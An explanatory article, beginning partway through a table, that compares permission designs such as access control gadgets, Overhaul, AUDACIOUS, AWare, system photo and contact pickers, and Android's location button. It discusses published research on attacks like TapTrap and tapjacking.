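| Exhausting the device | A website fills the disk with downloads | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Clickjacking | A security prompt appears just as the user clicks | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Faked user actions | A website forces a mouse drag | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
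| Attacks through shared content | Pasted text contains a script | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 36 of 44 (82%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |

The misses follow from the threat model. In seven of the nine, the user transferred malicious content, so the problem is what was transferred. The other two are autocomplete mistakes that a resource monitor's developer could repeat, such as filling in a credit card number on an unencrypted page.

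These percentages are easy to overinterpret because the designers classified the flaws themselves, and nobody tested the results by attacking a running system. The 61 preventable flaws are about a tenth of the 631, and the count leaves out any new flaws that the resource monitors might introduce. The count does support the narrower conclusion that most of the leaks, forced drags and badly timed prompts that browsers had been fixing as separate bugs had a common cause, which was that a website could get access without a real action by the user.

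### The cost of adopting gadgets

The researchers built gadgets into ServiceOS, a Microsoft research operating system, using about 2,500 lines of code. Most of the resource monitors were short, from 30 lines for the camera to 285 for the content picker. Adapting a browser took about 450 lines, and a website could then embed a camera gadget with a single HTML tag. For Microsoft Word, they wrote an add-in of about 145 lines that replaced the cut, copy and paste buttons and connected the Open and Save functions to the content picker. Dragging an object took 0.47 milliseconds per mouse movement, compared with 0.45 in Windows.

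*Tap-Wave-Rub* (2013) presents a rival approach that uses physical gestures to block malware. It objects that gadgets require a monitor for every resource and changes to both the kernel and apps.

It also points out that some services have no button to replace. People make a contactless payment by holding the phone against a reader, and having to tap a gadget as well would make this less convenient. The registered gestures in the gadget design could in principle cover this movement, but Roesner and colleagues built only keyboard and mouse versions.

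The objection about the kernel is harder to answer, because the low line counts for the browser and Word depend on an operating system that already isolated each piece of the screen from the others, and phones in 2012 did not. In an ordinary Android app, as Roesner, Fogarty and Kohno explain, a screen element controls the size of whatever is inside it and can intercept its input, so the app could interfere with a system button placed there. To find out what a real system would need, Roesner and Kohno (2013), in *Securing Embedded User Interfaces*, used a modified Android called LayerCake, in which one app can securely embed part of another, and made gadgets one of their test cases. Android's location button is a later product of the same idea.

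### A game whose squares are location buttons

Roesner and colleagues raise an objection to their own design. A malicious developer could write a tic-tac-toe game in which the circles are location gadgets. The player sees the gadgets and really taps them, so none of the protections stop the game, and each move sends the player's location to the developer. Another game could collect whatever the player last copied by promising that pressing Ctrl-V wins. A permission prompt would at least interrupt the game with a question about location.

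They reply that people learn to click through prompts, and that a malicious app can also persuade users to accept one. Because iOS generally prompted only once, one careless answer gave lasting access. They add that a developer who disguises a gadget shows clear criminal intent and faces legal action if caught, whereas a developer whose app merely requests more access than it needs can say it was for convenience.

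The claim that prompts don't work is too strong. People in the phone study by Cao and colleagues refused unexpected requests more often than expected ones, and a request for location in a tic-tac-toe game is highly unexpected. Some players would refuse the prompt but tap the gadget. The legal argument is useful only if someone discovers the trick and can find the developer.

The argument about lasting access is much stronger. In the same study, people still accepted most unexpected requests, and on phones of that time an app that got access could usually track them until they changed a setting. A player makes at most five moves in tic-tac-toe, so one-time gadgets would reveal the player's location at most five times, probably in the same place. The game also has to display recognizable location symbols on its board, unless the system lets developers redesign gadgets freely. The paper did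 not test whether players would understand those symbols.

For sensors, gadgets are the better choice because being fooled once does little harm. This argument fails for actions that do all their harm at once. Roesner and colleagues count wiping the phone and sending text messages among the things a gadget could control, and limiting an app to one use doesn't help if that use erases the phone. Such actions justify interrupting the user for a second, deliberate step. The Ctrl-V trick is also worse than the tic-tac-toe one, because a key combination shows no symbol and the clipboard may contain a password.

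Better protection of the screen won't settle this argument, because an attacker has no reason to hide a button that a user will press even when it is in full view. Huang and colleagues found that their defense could be very effective against clickjacking in the cases where clickjacking worked better than plain deception.

### TapTrap and the invisible screen

Phone users can still be tricked into tapping hidden buttons, an attack researchers call tapjacking. Attackers have also used it against permission prompts, so keeping prompts does not prevent it. OSV's vulnerability database entry *ASB-A-175190844* (2023) describes a flaw that let an app bypass Android's permission dialogs by covering them.

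Android's defenses focused on such coverings. A developer's note in e Foundation's copy of the Android code describes one defense, which adds up the opacity of the windows other apps have placed over a target and blocks the touch if too little of the target shows through.

Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025), in *TapTrap*, got around these defenses without covering anything. An Android app can open a screen that belongs to another app or to the system, and can choose the animation that plays as it opens. If the new screen fades in slowly enough, the user still sees the old one while the new one receives the touches. TU Wien Informatics describes a demonstration game in which players collect points by tapping bugs, placed so that the taps land on browser buttons the players can't see. The malicious app needs no permissions, and could use this trick to access sensitive data or even wipe the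 device.

All 20 people in a user study by Beer and colleagues missed at least one variant of the attack. The group was small, and missing one of several variants is easy, but relying on users to notice the attack would clearly not be enough. The researchers also examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable, but none carried out the attack.

Browsers fixed the flaw first. NVD's *CVE-2025-1939* records that the animation could have hidden what users were clicking when they granted a website sensitive permissions, and that Firefox 136 fixed this. According to TU Wien, Chrome and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had also fixed it by the time the university announced the findings. heise online's *GrapheneOS releases Android 16 in the stable channel* dates the GrapheneOS fix to July 2025 and reports that Google planned to follow later.

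Google released its own fix in December. Android (2025) rated the flaw High in that month's security bulletin and listed fixes for versions 13 to 16. The change by Wu (2025), a Google engineer, stops a window from receiving touches if it is supposed to be opaque but the system is showing it at less than half opacity. Google also changed the code that runs the animations, according to OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025). Phones that no longer get security updates remain exposed. *VsyncBreaker*, a 2026 conference talk by Cheng, presented further ways around Android's tapjacking defenses.

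The older defenses checked whether anything was in front of the button, not whether the user could see it. The 2012 rules for gadgets come closer to checking visibility, because they require the gadget to be opaque and fully visible for 200 milliseconds before it works. They would stop TapTrap if the kernel also counted transparency from an animation of the whole screen. Android's new rule is looser, since a window at 60% opacity still receives touches. It has to be looser because it applies to every window of every app, and a strict rule would make ordinary apps ignore taps whenever a screen was fading in. A system that draws its own permission buttons can apply the strict rule to only those buttons.

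## Tying access to ordinary clicks and key presses

Access control gadgets protect users only if developers put them in their apps and the operating system supports them. Ordinary desktop systems have neither, but their programs do receive clicks. A video call program turns on the camera just after the user clicks a button, while spyware turns it on without a click. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) used this difference to control access on Linux without changing the programs.

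Tying access to clicks and key presses fits what people expect. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* reports that users were much more likely to expect an app to use a resource after a related interaction than in the background. It suggests that separate permission dialogs might be unnecessary for resources that apps access mostly after such interactions.

### The two-second rule

Overhaul denies every program the camera, microphone, clipboard and screen contents by default. When the user clicks or types, the display manager, which draws windows and passes input to them, checks that the input came from a physical device. It then tells the kernel which program received the input and when. If that program requests the microphone, the kernel applies this rule:

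`allow if (time of request − time of latest real input to the program) < 2 seconds`

The researchers chose the threshold by experiment. Below one second, the rule could block legitimate programs, while two seconds was enough to avoid this.

Overhaul shows a message at the top of the screen when the kernel allows access to the camera or microphone. The message includes a picture the user chose earlier. Other programs don't have this picture, so they can't copy it into a fake message. Overhaul doesn't show these messages for copying and pasting.

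Many programs split their work between processes. In a browser, the main window may receive the click while a separate process for the tab opens the camera. Overhaul therefore copies the time of a program's latest input to any process the program starts or sends a message to. This keeps browsers working, but it also loosens the rule, because a background program can inherit a click if the program the user clicked sends it a message.

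Onarlioglu and colleagues tested Overhaul with 58 programs that use the camera, microphone or screen, and another 50 that use the clipboard. None broke, although delayed screenshots stopped working because the click expired before the picture was taken. Overhaul also blocked Skype from opening the camera when Skype launched at startup, which the researchers considered correct. The largest slowdown in any test was 3%. Opening the microphone 10 million times took 46.2 seconds instead of 45.2.

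The researchers then asked 46 computer science students to make a Skype call, and all of them found it the same as usual. Next, while the students searched the web, a hidden program tried to use the camera. Overhaul blocked it and displayed an alert. 24 students stopped what they were doing to report it, 16 mentioned it only when asked, and 6 had noticed nothing unusual. Missing the alert did no harm here, because Overhaul had already blocked the program. If a program misused a real click, the alert would be the user's only protection, but the study didn't test that case.

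For the longest test, the researchers wrote spyware that copied the clipboard, took screenshots and recorded sound. One researcher ran it for 21 days on two computers they used every day, only one of which had Overhaul. The spyware collected bank account details, passwords copied from a password manager, and voice recordings from the unprotected computer, but nothing from the one with Overhaul. However, this spyware ran in the background and never received a click, so it was the kind that the rule blocks. The test provides little evidence about spyware hidden inside a program that people use.

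### A click meant for something else

If a photo editor contains spyware, it can open the microphone half a second after the user clicks Crop. Overhaul allows this because the editor received a real click and made the request in time. Key presses count too, so a malicious word processor nearly always has input less than two seconds old while someone types a letter in it. Overhaul checks the time only when a program opens the microphone, so a program that has opened it can keep recording for an hour.

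In *AWare*, Petracca, Reineh and colleagues (2017) call this kind of attack operation switching, because the app changes what a button does. They also say that under a timing rule, one app could steal a click meant for another by making its request first. That doesn't fit Overhaul's published design, in which the kernel records each click for the process that received it. The other app would need to inherit the click through a message.

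Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledged that Overhaul can't match each click to a precise intention and that it gives weaker guarantees than gadgets do. They accepted these limits so that existing programs would work unchanged. As a next step, they proposed analyzing programs to connect the user's intention, the input and the device access more closely.

### Checking the app before release

*AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) used program analysis to bring gadgets to Android without modifying the operating system. Its gadgets come in a library that developers build into their apps. This makes the system easier to adopt, but the kernel no longer separates the gadget from the app around it. The app's own code could fake a tap on the gadget or open the camera without it.

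AUDACIOUS checks for such code before the app is released. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, checks that the app doesn't create false input events, bypass the library or send sensitive information where it shouldn't go. *Library for AUDACIOUS*, the project's code page, links to a modified version of SPARTA, a tool for checking how information can flow through an Android app. The 2012 gadgets didn't limit where an app could send data.

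Other tricks depend on what is on the screen, so the library checks for them while the app is running. According to Petracca and colleagues, it checks that the text is not misleading, that the button stands out from its background, and that nothing covers it. It also checks that the tap comes in the right place at the right time.

Unlike Overhaul, AUDACIOUS requires work from developers. They have to replace an app's own buttons with the library's and ensure that the code passes the analysis, as Ringer and colleagues did when they converted real open-source apps. An app store or an employer would also have to reject apps that fail, because unmodified Android will install an app that never used the library and let it request ordinary permissions.

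### Remembering the button and the screen

AWare, a modified version of Android, lets developers keep their own buttons. It learns what each one does by asking the user once. The user's answer applies to an operation binding, a record with six parts:

`b = (app, S, op, e, w, c)`

These are the app, the set of sensors it wants, the operation (such as recording video), the user's input event, the widget or button that received it, and the configuration of the screen around the button.

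When the user taps a button and the app then requests a sensor, AWare assembles the binding and checks whether the user has approved it before. If not, a prompt names the app, the sensors and the operation, and shows the button. On phones with a fingerprint reader, only the owner's fingerprint can approve it. After approval, AWare allows the same operation without a prompt whenever all six parts of the binding match. If the photo editor's Crop button requests the microphone, no approved binding matches, so AWare prompts the user about Crop and the microphone.

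The configuration covers the window's position, background, borders and title, the arrangement of its controls, and the order in which the app's windows open. If a malicious app jumps from the background to cover another app with a copy of that app's screen, the order doesn't match what the user approved, and a prompt appears with the malicious app's real name.

Petracca and colleagues tested AWare against four attacks with 90 people, in six groups of 15 that each used a different system. The table shows how many people in four of these groups fell for each attack.

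| Attack | Android's first-use prompt | Timing rule | Gadgets with AUDACIOUS's screen checks | AWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo button also records sound | 14 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A video button appears on a photo screen | 13 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| A video button replaces the photo button for one of six pictures | 13 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| A malicious app imitates a note-taking app | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

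The timing rule did no better than Android's ordinary prompts, because every attack began with a real tap. Gadgets completely stopped the attack in the first row, since the system controls what a gadget does and a photo gadget can't record sound. Roesner and colleagues had deliberately excluded the fourth attack from their design.

The finding about the video buttons is more troubling for gadgets. The buttons accurately showed a video symbol, but 13 of 15 people who had set out to take a photo tapped them anyway. This suggests that many players of the tic-tac-toe game would also overlook its location symbols, at least while concentrating on their moves.

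AWare's lead is partly due to the experiment's design. Every attack changed some part of the binding, so people using AWare received a prompt describing the unwanted operation just before it happened. The other groups received no new prompt. All participants also knew that attacks on their audio and video were possible. The experiment therefore shows that alert people read a specific prompt when something has changed, but not that they would still read it after months of harmless prompts.

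Users would at least see few prompts. In a second study, 24 people used 21 popular apps for a week on phones with AWare. They answered an average of 2.28 more prompts per app than they would have under Android's first-use system. For Snapchat, AWare prompted them about 6 times and automatically allowed about 5,300 operations.

To stop an app from collecting several approved ways to do the same thing, AWare deletes an old binding when the user approves a new one that partly matches it. Taken literally, this rule would make an app with two legitimate record buttons prompt again each time the user switched between them. This was probably uncommon, since users saw few prompts in the week-long study.

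AWare passed all but five of 126,686 automated compatibility tests on 1,000 apps. The failures included an app that takes a picture when someone smiles and another that takes one when someone claps. A later version let users give such apps lasting access after a warning, which brought back the broad permission that AWare was meant to replace.

### One click on Record, two requests

Suppose a voice memo app requests the microphone just after the user clicks Record, then requests it again to make a hidden recording. Under AWare, the user has already approved the Record button. Under AUDACIOUS, the Record button comes from the library, but the hidden request bypasses the library. The outcome of the hidden request depends on when the app makes it.

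| Microphone request | Overhaul | AUDACIOUS | AWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the memo, 0.3 seconds after the click on Record | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Hidden, 1.5 seconds after the same click | Allows it | Rejects the app before release | Has no reason in the binding to refuse it |
| Hidden, a minute later, with no further input | Blocks it | Rejects the app before release | Blocks it and alerts the user |
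| Hidden, 0.3 seconds after a click on Play | Allows it | Rejects the app before release | Prompts about Play and the microphone |

The AUDACIOUS column assumes that the analysis finds the hidden request. If the app instead copied the memo and sent the copy elsewhere, the information-flow check would have to detect this. Neither of the other systems checks where a recording goes.

A hidden recording that starts 1.5 seconds after the click at first captures only what the user is already recording, but it does harm if it continues after the user clicks Stop. Overhaul's alert disappears after a few seconds, while AWare displays a message naming the app and the sensor until the recording ends.

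### What a click is evidence of

Recent input proves that someone was at the device and using that program, but not that they wanted what the program did next. A lack of input doesn't prove that access is unwanted, either. Petracca and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which 75% of operations that required a permission happened with the screen off or the app in the background. A timing rule covering all of these would block much of what phones normally do, which is why Overhaul and AWare concentrate on resources such as the camera and microphone.

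If the system controls a button's appearance, a tap proves that the user had the chance to see what the button does. That is stronger evidence, because the app can't later give the tap another meaning. But it doesn't prove that the user looked, as the people who tapped the video symbol showed.

A matching context means that the user has already answered a permission prompt and approved the same operation from the same button on a similar screen. If the user approved a malicious request without reading the prompt, AWare will keep allowing it without asking again, unless they notice the on-screen message or check the log. AWare also leaves text and pictures out of the comparison because they change in normal use, so an app can keep an approved button in place, change the words above it, and still match the approved context.

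## Photo pickers, contact pickers and share sheets on phones

A tap on a thumbnail in a photo picker is much less ambiguous than the clicks that Overhaul and AWare had to interpret. iOS and Android now have system pickers for both photos and contacts.

### From the tap to the photo

Apple introduced the current iPhone picker, PHPicker, with iOS 14 in 2020. An older image picker had worked without a permission prompt since iOS 11, but it lacked search and didn't let users select several photos at once.

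Suppose someone is listing a bicycle for sale and wants to add three photos. Apple's *Meet the new Photos picker* describes the exchange between the app and the system:

1. The app sets a limit on the number of photos and can restrict the type, for example to still images. The default limit is one, and zero means no limit.
2. The picker opens over the app. The user searches or scrolls, marks three photos and taps Add.
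3. The app receives three item providers, which are objects it can use to load the chosen photos. If the user cancels, it receives an empty list.

The app can also request each photo's identifier in the library. Like the file names that caused trouble at Tymshare, this identifier is only a name and grants no access by itself, so an app can't use it to fetch the photo without permission for the photo library.

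Since iOS 15, an app can open the photo picker with earlier choices already selected, so the user can deselect some of them. According to Apple's *Improve access to Photos in your app*, the picker returns only an identifier, and no data, for photos that the app selected. Without that rule, an app could obtain a photo it had never received by selecting it in advance and waiting for the user to tap Add.

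Android's photo picker, introduced in Android 13, gives the app an address for each photo the user picks and permission to read it. The system can revoke that permission. Google supplies the picker to many older phones through Google Play services. On phones without it, Google's standard library for developers opens the system's file chooser instead.

Many of the photos in a library may not be on the phone. Google's *Create a cloud media provider for Android* explains that the picker fetches thumbnails from the cloud service as the user scrolls. After the user chooses a cloud photo, the picker creates an address for it, and the app can read the photo but not change it. On an iPhone that keeps its full-size photos in iCloud, the chosen photo downloads when the app loads it.

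On Android, the broad photo permission covers only files on the phone, while the photo picker also offers the user's cloud library. A developer who uses the picker instead of the permission can therefore give users more photos to choose from.

### The location inside the photo

A photo file can also contain the coordinates of where the photo was taken. The thumbnail doesn't show them, so tapping it is poor evidence that the user wants to share them.

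Apple's picker includes this information by default. Apple's *Embed the Photos Picker in your app* (2023) introduced an Options menu where users can remove it, but they have to know the menu is there. The menu doesn't work with apps that use the older image picker or have access to the full library.

Android's picker removes the location from photos by default. This protects users better, but it caused a problem for apps that need the location. One developer wrote on Google Issue Tracker that their app had switched to the picker, then switched back after they realized it removed this data. By returning to its old design, the app went back to requesting permission for the whole library.

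In August 2026 Google added an interface that lets the user decide whether to share photo locations with an app. According to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026), a user who agrees isn't asked again for that app. A button in the corner of the picker turns the sharing off. The photo editor Snapseed already shows the new prompt.

This brings back a permission prompt and a lasting grant, but the grant applies only to photos the user picks. A careless answer therefore reveals where the user took those photos, but nothing about the rest of the library.

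### Pickers that look like part of the app

Developers often want photos to appear beside a message or form instead of in a window that covers it. Apple and Google both offer embedded pickers for this. In Google Messages, for example, recent photos appear just below the camera button, and the user can expand the picker to browse the whole library.

The system still draws the embedded picker, in an area the app can't read. On Android, the app can't draw over it either, according to Google's *The Embedded Photo Picker*. Developers can change the picker's size and accent color, but the color must be opaque and neither too dark nor too bright, according to Google's developer guide to the picker. Apple lets developers hide the search bar, the toolbar and the buttons. Both companies in effect give developers a fixed set of options, the middle policy that Roesner and colleagues considered for gadgets.

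Embedding can also change when the app gets a photo. In the full-size picker, a user choosing several photos can review them before tapping Add. An embedded picker can instead pass each photo to the app as soon as the user marks it, which lets the app show a preview immediately. If the user taps a private photo by mistake, the app gets it before they can unmark it. On Android, unmarking the photo withdraws the app's access, but the app may already have copied it. Requiring the user to tap Add is safer for large selections, where a stray tap is more likely.

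An embedded picker can also alarm people, because they see all their photos inside an app they never gave permission to. The first time one appears on an iPhone, iOS explains that the app can access only the photos they select. After that, a privacy badge marks the picker. The badge is weak proof of this, because an app with full library access could draw its own grid and copy the badge onto it.

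### Limited access and the standing list

iOS 14 also introduced limited library access, which looks similar to a picker but works differently. When an app requests the photo library, the prompt includes an option to select photos. The user marks some, and the app can then read those photos whenever it likes.

Apple's *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app* (2020) describes the list as a filter. The app asks for the library as before, and the system returns only the photos on the list. This works even with apps written before the feature existed. When such an app checks its permission in the old way, iOS reports that it has access but not that the access is limited, so the app treats the photos on the list as the whole library. When an app saves a photo, iOS adds it to the list.

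The picker always shows the whole library, regardless of this list, and choosing a photo in it doesn't add that photo to the list. A user may therefore send a photo through the picker and later wonder why it is missing from the app's own gallery. A user who marks 30 photos in the permission window, thinking they are sending them once, makes a more serious mistake, because the app gets lasting access to all 30.

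Choosing photos in a picker is part of the user's task. With a limited list, the user has to predict which photos the app will need. The list grants much less access than a broad permission, but it has the same basic weakness, because the app can read the listed photos later without any action by the user.

Some apps do need access to the whole photo library. Apple's examples are camera apps and apps for browsing, editing and backing up a library. Developers may also request this access because a picker, even a good one, leaves something out. For example, Apple's picker delivers a Cinematic mode video with the background blur already applied, so an app that wants to edit the focus has to request library access.

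Android added its own option for limited photo access in version 14. According to Google's guide to partial photo access, if a developer hasn't updated an app for this option, the system treats the user's choice as a one-time permission and withdraws it some time after the app leaves the screen. The user then has to choose again. Apps that already had full access when the phone was upgraded to Android 14 keep it unless the user changes it in settings.

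Apple does more to remind users of access they have already granted. In iOS 17, the phone shows how many photos and videos full access would expose and periodically gives users the option to change the access level.

### Android 17's Contact Picker, step by step

A contact card can hold a birthday, a home address and several phone numbers. Until recently, an Android app that wanted one phone number often requested `READ_CONTACTS`, a permission for the whole address book. In *Contact Picker*, Walker (2026) announced an Android 17 replacement that lets the user choose which contacts to share and gives the app only certain fields from each contact's card.

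Suppose someone wants to invite two friends to a dinner through an event app, which needs their phone numbers.

1. The app sends the system an intent, a message asking for an action, named `ACTION_PICK_CONTACTS`. It specifies the fields it wants, in this case phone numbers, and can set a limit on the number of contacts. The default limit is 50 and the maximum is 100.
2. The picker reads the address book and shows the contacts that have phone numbers. A notice, which the app can't remove, tells the user which fields the app is requesting.
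3. The user marks the two friends, checks the selection and confirms it. They can also switch to contacts in another profile on the phone, such as a work profile.
4. The picker writes the selection into a session record and ties it to the app's user ID. Only the system's picker has permission to create these records, so an app can't write one for itself.
5. The app receives a single address, beginning with `content://com.android.providers.contacts.picker.sessions`, and temporary permission to read from it. It uses this address to read both phone numbers in one request.
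6. A clean-up job runs periodically and deletes session data more than 24 hours old.

According to Google's *Android Contact Picker*, the table of sessions holds at most 5,000 rows. If it fills up, the system deletes the oldest rows first, so a session can end early. A session can also last slightly more than a day, depending on when the clean-up job runs.

In this example the app never receives the friends' birthdays or home addresses, but it can read their names. Walker's sample code requests only email addresses and phone numbers, yet it also reads each person's display name, which an app needs to show the user whom they invited.

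As with lasting grants for files, Android keeps the record itself and gives the app only an address. Another app that obtained the address would still need permission to read from it.

Android 17 automatically opens the new contact picker when an app uses the older `ACTION_PICK` intent to request a phone number, an email address or a contact, so these apps don't need an update to use it. Developers need to update their apps to let users select several people at once.

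### Sharing part of an address book on iOS

iOS already had a contact picker that required no permission. It shows the whole address book and gives the app a one-time snapshot of the contacts the user selects. iOS 18 added limited access in 2024 for apps that need contacts repeatedly, as Apple's *Meet the Contact Access Button* (2024) explains. The permission prompt now has two stages. The user first decides whether to share any contacts, then chooses between sharing some and sharing all.

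| Design | What the app can read | Can the app edit the address book? | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 17 Contact Picker | Requested fields of the selected contacts, up to 100 people | No | About a day |
| iOS contact picker | A snapshot of the selected contacts | No | One delivery |
| iOS 18 limited access | The contacts on the app's list | Yes, including adding contacts | Until the user changes it |
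| iOS full access | Every contact, including later ones | Yes | Until the user changes it |

Limited contact access on iOS is therefore closer to the limited photo library than to Android's Contact Picker. It suits an app that checks which of the user's friends have joined, because the app can check the same people again later. An app can let the user add to the list through another selection window or through a system button that adds a single contact. An app that only needs to send one invitation can use Apple's or Google's contact picker, which gives it less access.

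Apple has applied the same distinction to financial records. In Apple's *What's new in privacy*, an expense app uses a picker to get the transactions that a user wants reimbursed. A budgeting app needs new transactions as they happen, so the user chooses the accounts and the earliest date to share. Apple must also approve the budgeting app before the app can request this ongoing access. Choosing the date lets someone share this year's spending without revealing earlier years.

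Some developers expected the change to contacts to hurt them, because social apps have long grown by matching address books. *Did Apple just kill social apps?* (Roose, 2024) reported that the startup adviser Nikita Bier called the change "the end of the world". Bier had seen data from startups suggesting that contact sharing had dropped significantly. In some apps, the number of users sharing ten or fewer contacts had risen by as much as 25%.

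These figures come from one adviser with an interest in the outcome, and the article names no apps and gives no baseline. If the 25% is a relative increase, it could mean a change from 8% of users to 10%. The figure also fits Apple's more optimistic prediction that people who would previously have refused might now share a few contacts. Telling the two explanations apart would require published data on how many users shared no contacts before and after iOS 18.

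The complaint about competition is stronger. Established social networks keep the address books they have already collected, while a new app starts with only the contacts its users select. Apple's iMessage doesn't have to request contacts at all. These advantages are reasons to apply the rule to Apple and to limit what established companies keep, not to give every new app a user's entire address book.

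### Share sheets start from the photo

A user opens a picker from the app that will receive the photo, but opens a share sheet from the photo in the gallery. After the user taps Share, the system lists the apps that can accept the photo, and the user taps one.

An app that receives a photo needs the file's location and permission to read it, as Esper explains in an account of Android's picker, and sharing provides both. On Android, the gallery puts the photo's address in an intent and attaches temporary permission to read it, and the system passes the intent to the app the user chose. On iOS, the system starts a small component of the receiving app, called a share extension, and gives it the photo. The receiving app doesn't need access to the photo library on either system.

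When a user shares a photo through a share sheet, the gallery app passes on its own access to that photo. The user taps once to choose the photo and once to choose who gets it. In a picker, the user chooses only what to share, because they opened the picker from the app that will receive it.

The likely mistakes also differ, since a user may tap the wrong photo in a picker but the wrong app in a share sheet. That app receives the photo even if the user closes its window without posting anything.

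The system also relies on the gallery app to attach the photo the user was looking at. A malicious gallery app could attach a different one. This adds little risk, since an app that can read the whole library and use the internet could send the photos somewhere without the user tapping Share.

A share sheet starts in the app that holds the photo, so it can't replace a picker when the task starts in the receiving app, such as filling in a form that requires a photo. An app that supports both has little reason to request access to the photo library just to send or upload a few pictures.

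### What researchers and companies have measured

Before the pickers became common, many apps requested permissions that gave access to all of a user's photos. *PhotoSafer* (2018) examined 200 top free Android apps from the download site Apkpure and found that 82% requested such a permission. In *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021), about 60% of the iOS apps had the photo library permission, making it the most common permission among them. The share of apps that read whole libraries may have been lower, since users can refuse a permission and apps may not use every permission they request.

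No one appears to have published a count of how many apps have since replaced these permissions with a picker. When Google released the first preview of Android 14, XDA Developers wrote that "far too few apps" used the picker, but gave no number. Later evidence is limited to individual cases. Google Messages replaced its own photo window with the embedded picker, and Google (2025) presented Snap as another adopter. Google's app store now restricts broad photo permissions, which should increase adoption.

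There is even less evidence about how well people understand what a picker lets an app see. In 2021 Apple acknowledged that some people might assume an app could see their entire library when it had only used the picker. It added a section to the privacy settings listing such apps and explaining what they could access. The explanation and badge in iOS 17 address the same misunderstanding. Apple gave no figures showing how common the misunderstanding was or whether these additions reduced it.

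No study seems to have measured over-selection, in which people share more photos or contacts than their task requires. People could easily do this by accident, for example by selecting a whole row of similar pictures to choose among later. Researchers could give people a task that needs three photos and count how many they share through a picker, a limited list and a full permission. They could then ask participants which photos the app could still read.

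A user who selects ten photos instead of three still exposes far less than the whole library. But without such a study, nobody can say how often people confuse a picker with a limited list, or how much of the picker's protection they lose by selecting too much.

### Copies, and people who never chose

Google advises developers to save the data from the Contact Picker immediately, because the address the app uses to read it will stop working. As with photos, the time limit doesn't affect saved copies, so an app can keep a friend's number for years or send it to another company.

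Once an app has a user's contacts, only rules limit what the developer can do with them. In June 2018 Apple prohibited developers from building contact databases for their own use and from selling such data, but Fortune (2018) noted that Apple didn't add a technical barrier.

Sharing contacts raises a further problem because the phone number belongs to someone else. The user who selects a friend knows why the app requests the number, but the friend may not know the app exists. Researchers call this interdependent privacy: one person's privacy depends on the choices of others. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) cites earlier work on address books as an example.

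Even if each user shares only a few contacts through a picker, an app can still learn a person's number when many of its users have it. Suppose 20 users have the same person's number, and each has a 5% chance of selecting that person in the picker. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them shares the number is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the app instead asked for full access to address books, it would get the number as soon as one of the 20 accepted the prompt.

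The Contact Picker also helps the friend by limiting which fields the app receives. If 20 people share only the friend's phone number, the app doesn't get the friend's birthday or home address from any of them. Each selection still links the friend to the user who made it, so the app can infer who knows whom. Preventing that would require the friend's consent or a limit on what the app does with its copies, and the picker provides neither.

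## Buttons that grant location, clipboard or contacts on a tap

A picker works when the user has several things to choose from. A phone has only one current location and one clipboard, so the user decides only when the app may read them. Apple and Google handle these cases with buttons that the system draws inside the app. These buttons are the closest design on ordinary phones to the access control gadgets of 2012.

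### Android 17's location button

Suppose a cinema app offers to find showings nearby. Android Developers' *LocationButtonProvider*, part of Google's reference for app makers, and its companion pages describe how the app gets the user's location:

1. The app opens a session with the system and specifies the button's size, colors and label.
2. A separate system process draws the button. The app reserves a space for it in its layout, and the button appears there on top of the app's own window.
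3. The user taps the button, and the system handles the tap.
4. If Android grants access, it notifies the app, which can then read the phone's precise location.

Android's button gives the app permission to read the location for the whole session, whereas the 2012 camera gadget delivered a single photo. Someone who taps the button once to find a cinema and keeps the app open on the way there could reveal the entire route. However, Android 17 shows an indicator whenever a non-system app reads the location. Tapping the indicator lists the apps that did so recently and lets the user change their permissions (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026, *Redefining Location Privacy*).

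Developers can change the button's colors, outline, shape and size, but not its location icon. They can choose one of five labels, such as "Use precise location" or "Near my precise location", or leave the label out. Android Developers' *LocationButtonRequest.Builder* sets out the limits. The system makes the background opaque and adjusts the text and icon colors if their contrast with it is below 4.5:1. The button must be between 48 and 136 dp high, or roughly 8 to 22 millimeters. (A dp is Android's unit of length on the screen, nominally 1/160 of an inch.)

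The padding around the button's contents must be between 4 and 8 dp. According to Android Developers' *androidx.core.locationbutton*, this stops an app from surrounding a small button with a large invisible area that accepts taps. If the app places anything over the button, even a translucent shadow, Android silently ignores all taps on it, whereas the 2012 design greyed out a covered gadget.

All five labels name the resource but not a purpose, so Google doesn't need separate buttons for finding shops, checking in and filling in an address. The app still writes the text around the button, so it can mislead people about what the tap is for. A tap on a button without a label is even weaker evidence that the user meant to grant access, since most people in the AWare experiment overlooked an accurate symbol. The limits on size and color wouldn't stop a developer from building a tic-tac-toe board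 out of nine location icons, so that players share their location by making a move.

An app with the location button can still show the ordinary permission prompt and ask for lasting access to the precise location. To give up that option, the developer adds a flag to the app's manifest:

`android:usesPermissionFlags="onlyForLocationButton"`

An app with this flag can get a user's precise location only through the button. The flag doesn't cover approximate location, which has its own permission. Google makes the flag optional in the system, but its app store requires the button for apps that need a precise location only briefly.

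### The dialog behind the first tap

Google presents the button as a replacement for repeated prompts. But according to a comment in the sample code in Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button*, the app gets a result once the user taps the button "and makes a decision on the permission dialog". On its own, this comment suggests that every tap leads to a prompt.

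According to Android Developers' *LocationButtonClient*, Android shows a consent dialog the first time the user taps the button. If the user agrees, the app gets access for that session, and in later sessions the tap alone is enough. If the user declines, Android doesn't notify the app, so an app that follows the sample code and waits for a refusal may wait indefinitely. The app receives a negative result only when the user has consented but some other system restriction blocks access.

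Google's help page for users, *Manage location permissions for apps*, instead describes the prompt as appearing the first few times, after which Android remembers whether the user allowed or denied access. Under either account, someone who uses the button to search for a cinema once a week would answer only one or a few prompts, compared with 52 a year if they chose "only this time" in the ordinary prompt.

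So a tap is enough only after the user has approved the button in that app. This resembles AWare's remembered approvals, except that Android draws the button, so the system doesn't have to determine what the button does. The approval lasts, but it is much narrower than a lasting location permission, since the app gets no location until the user taps the button.

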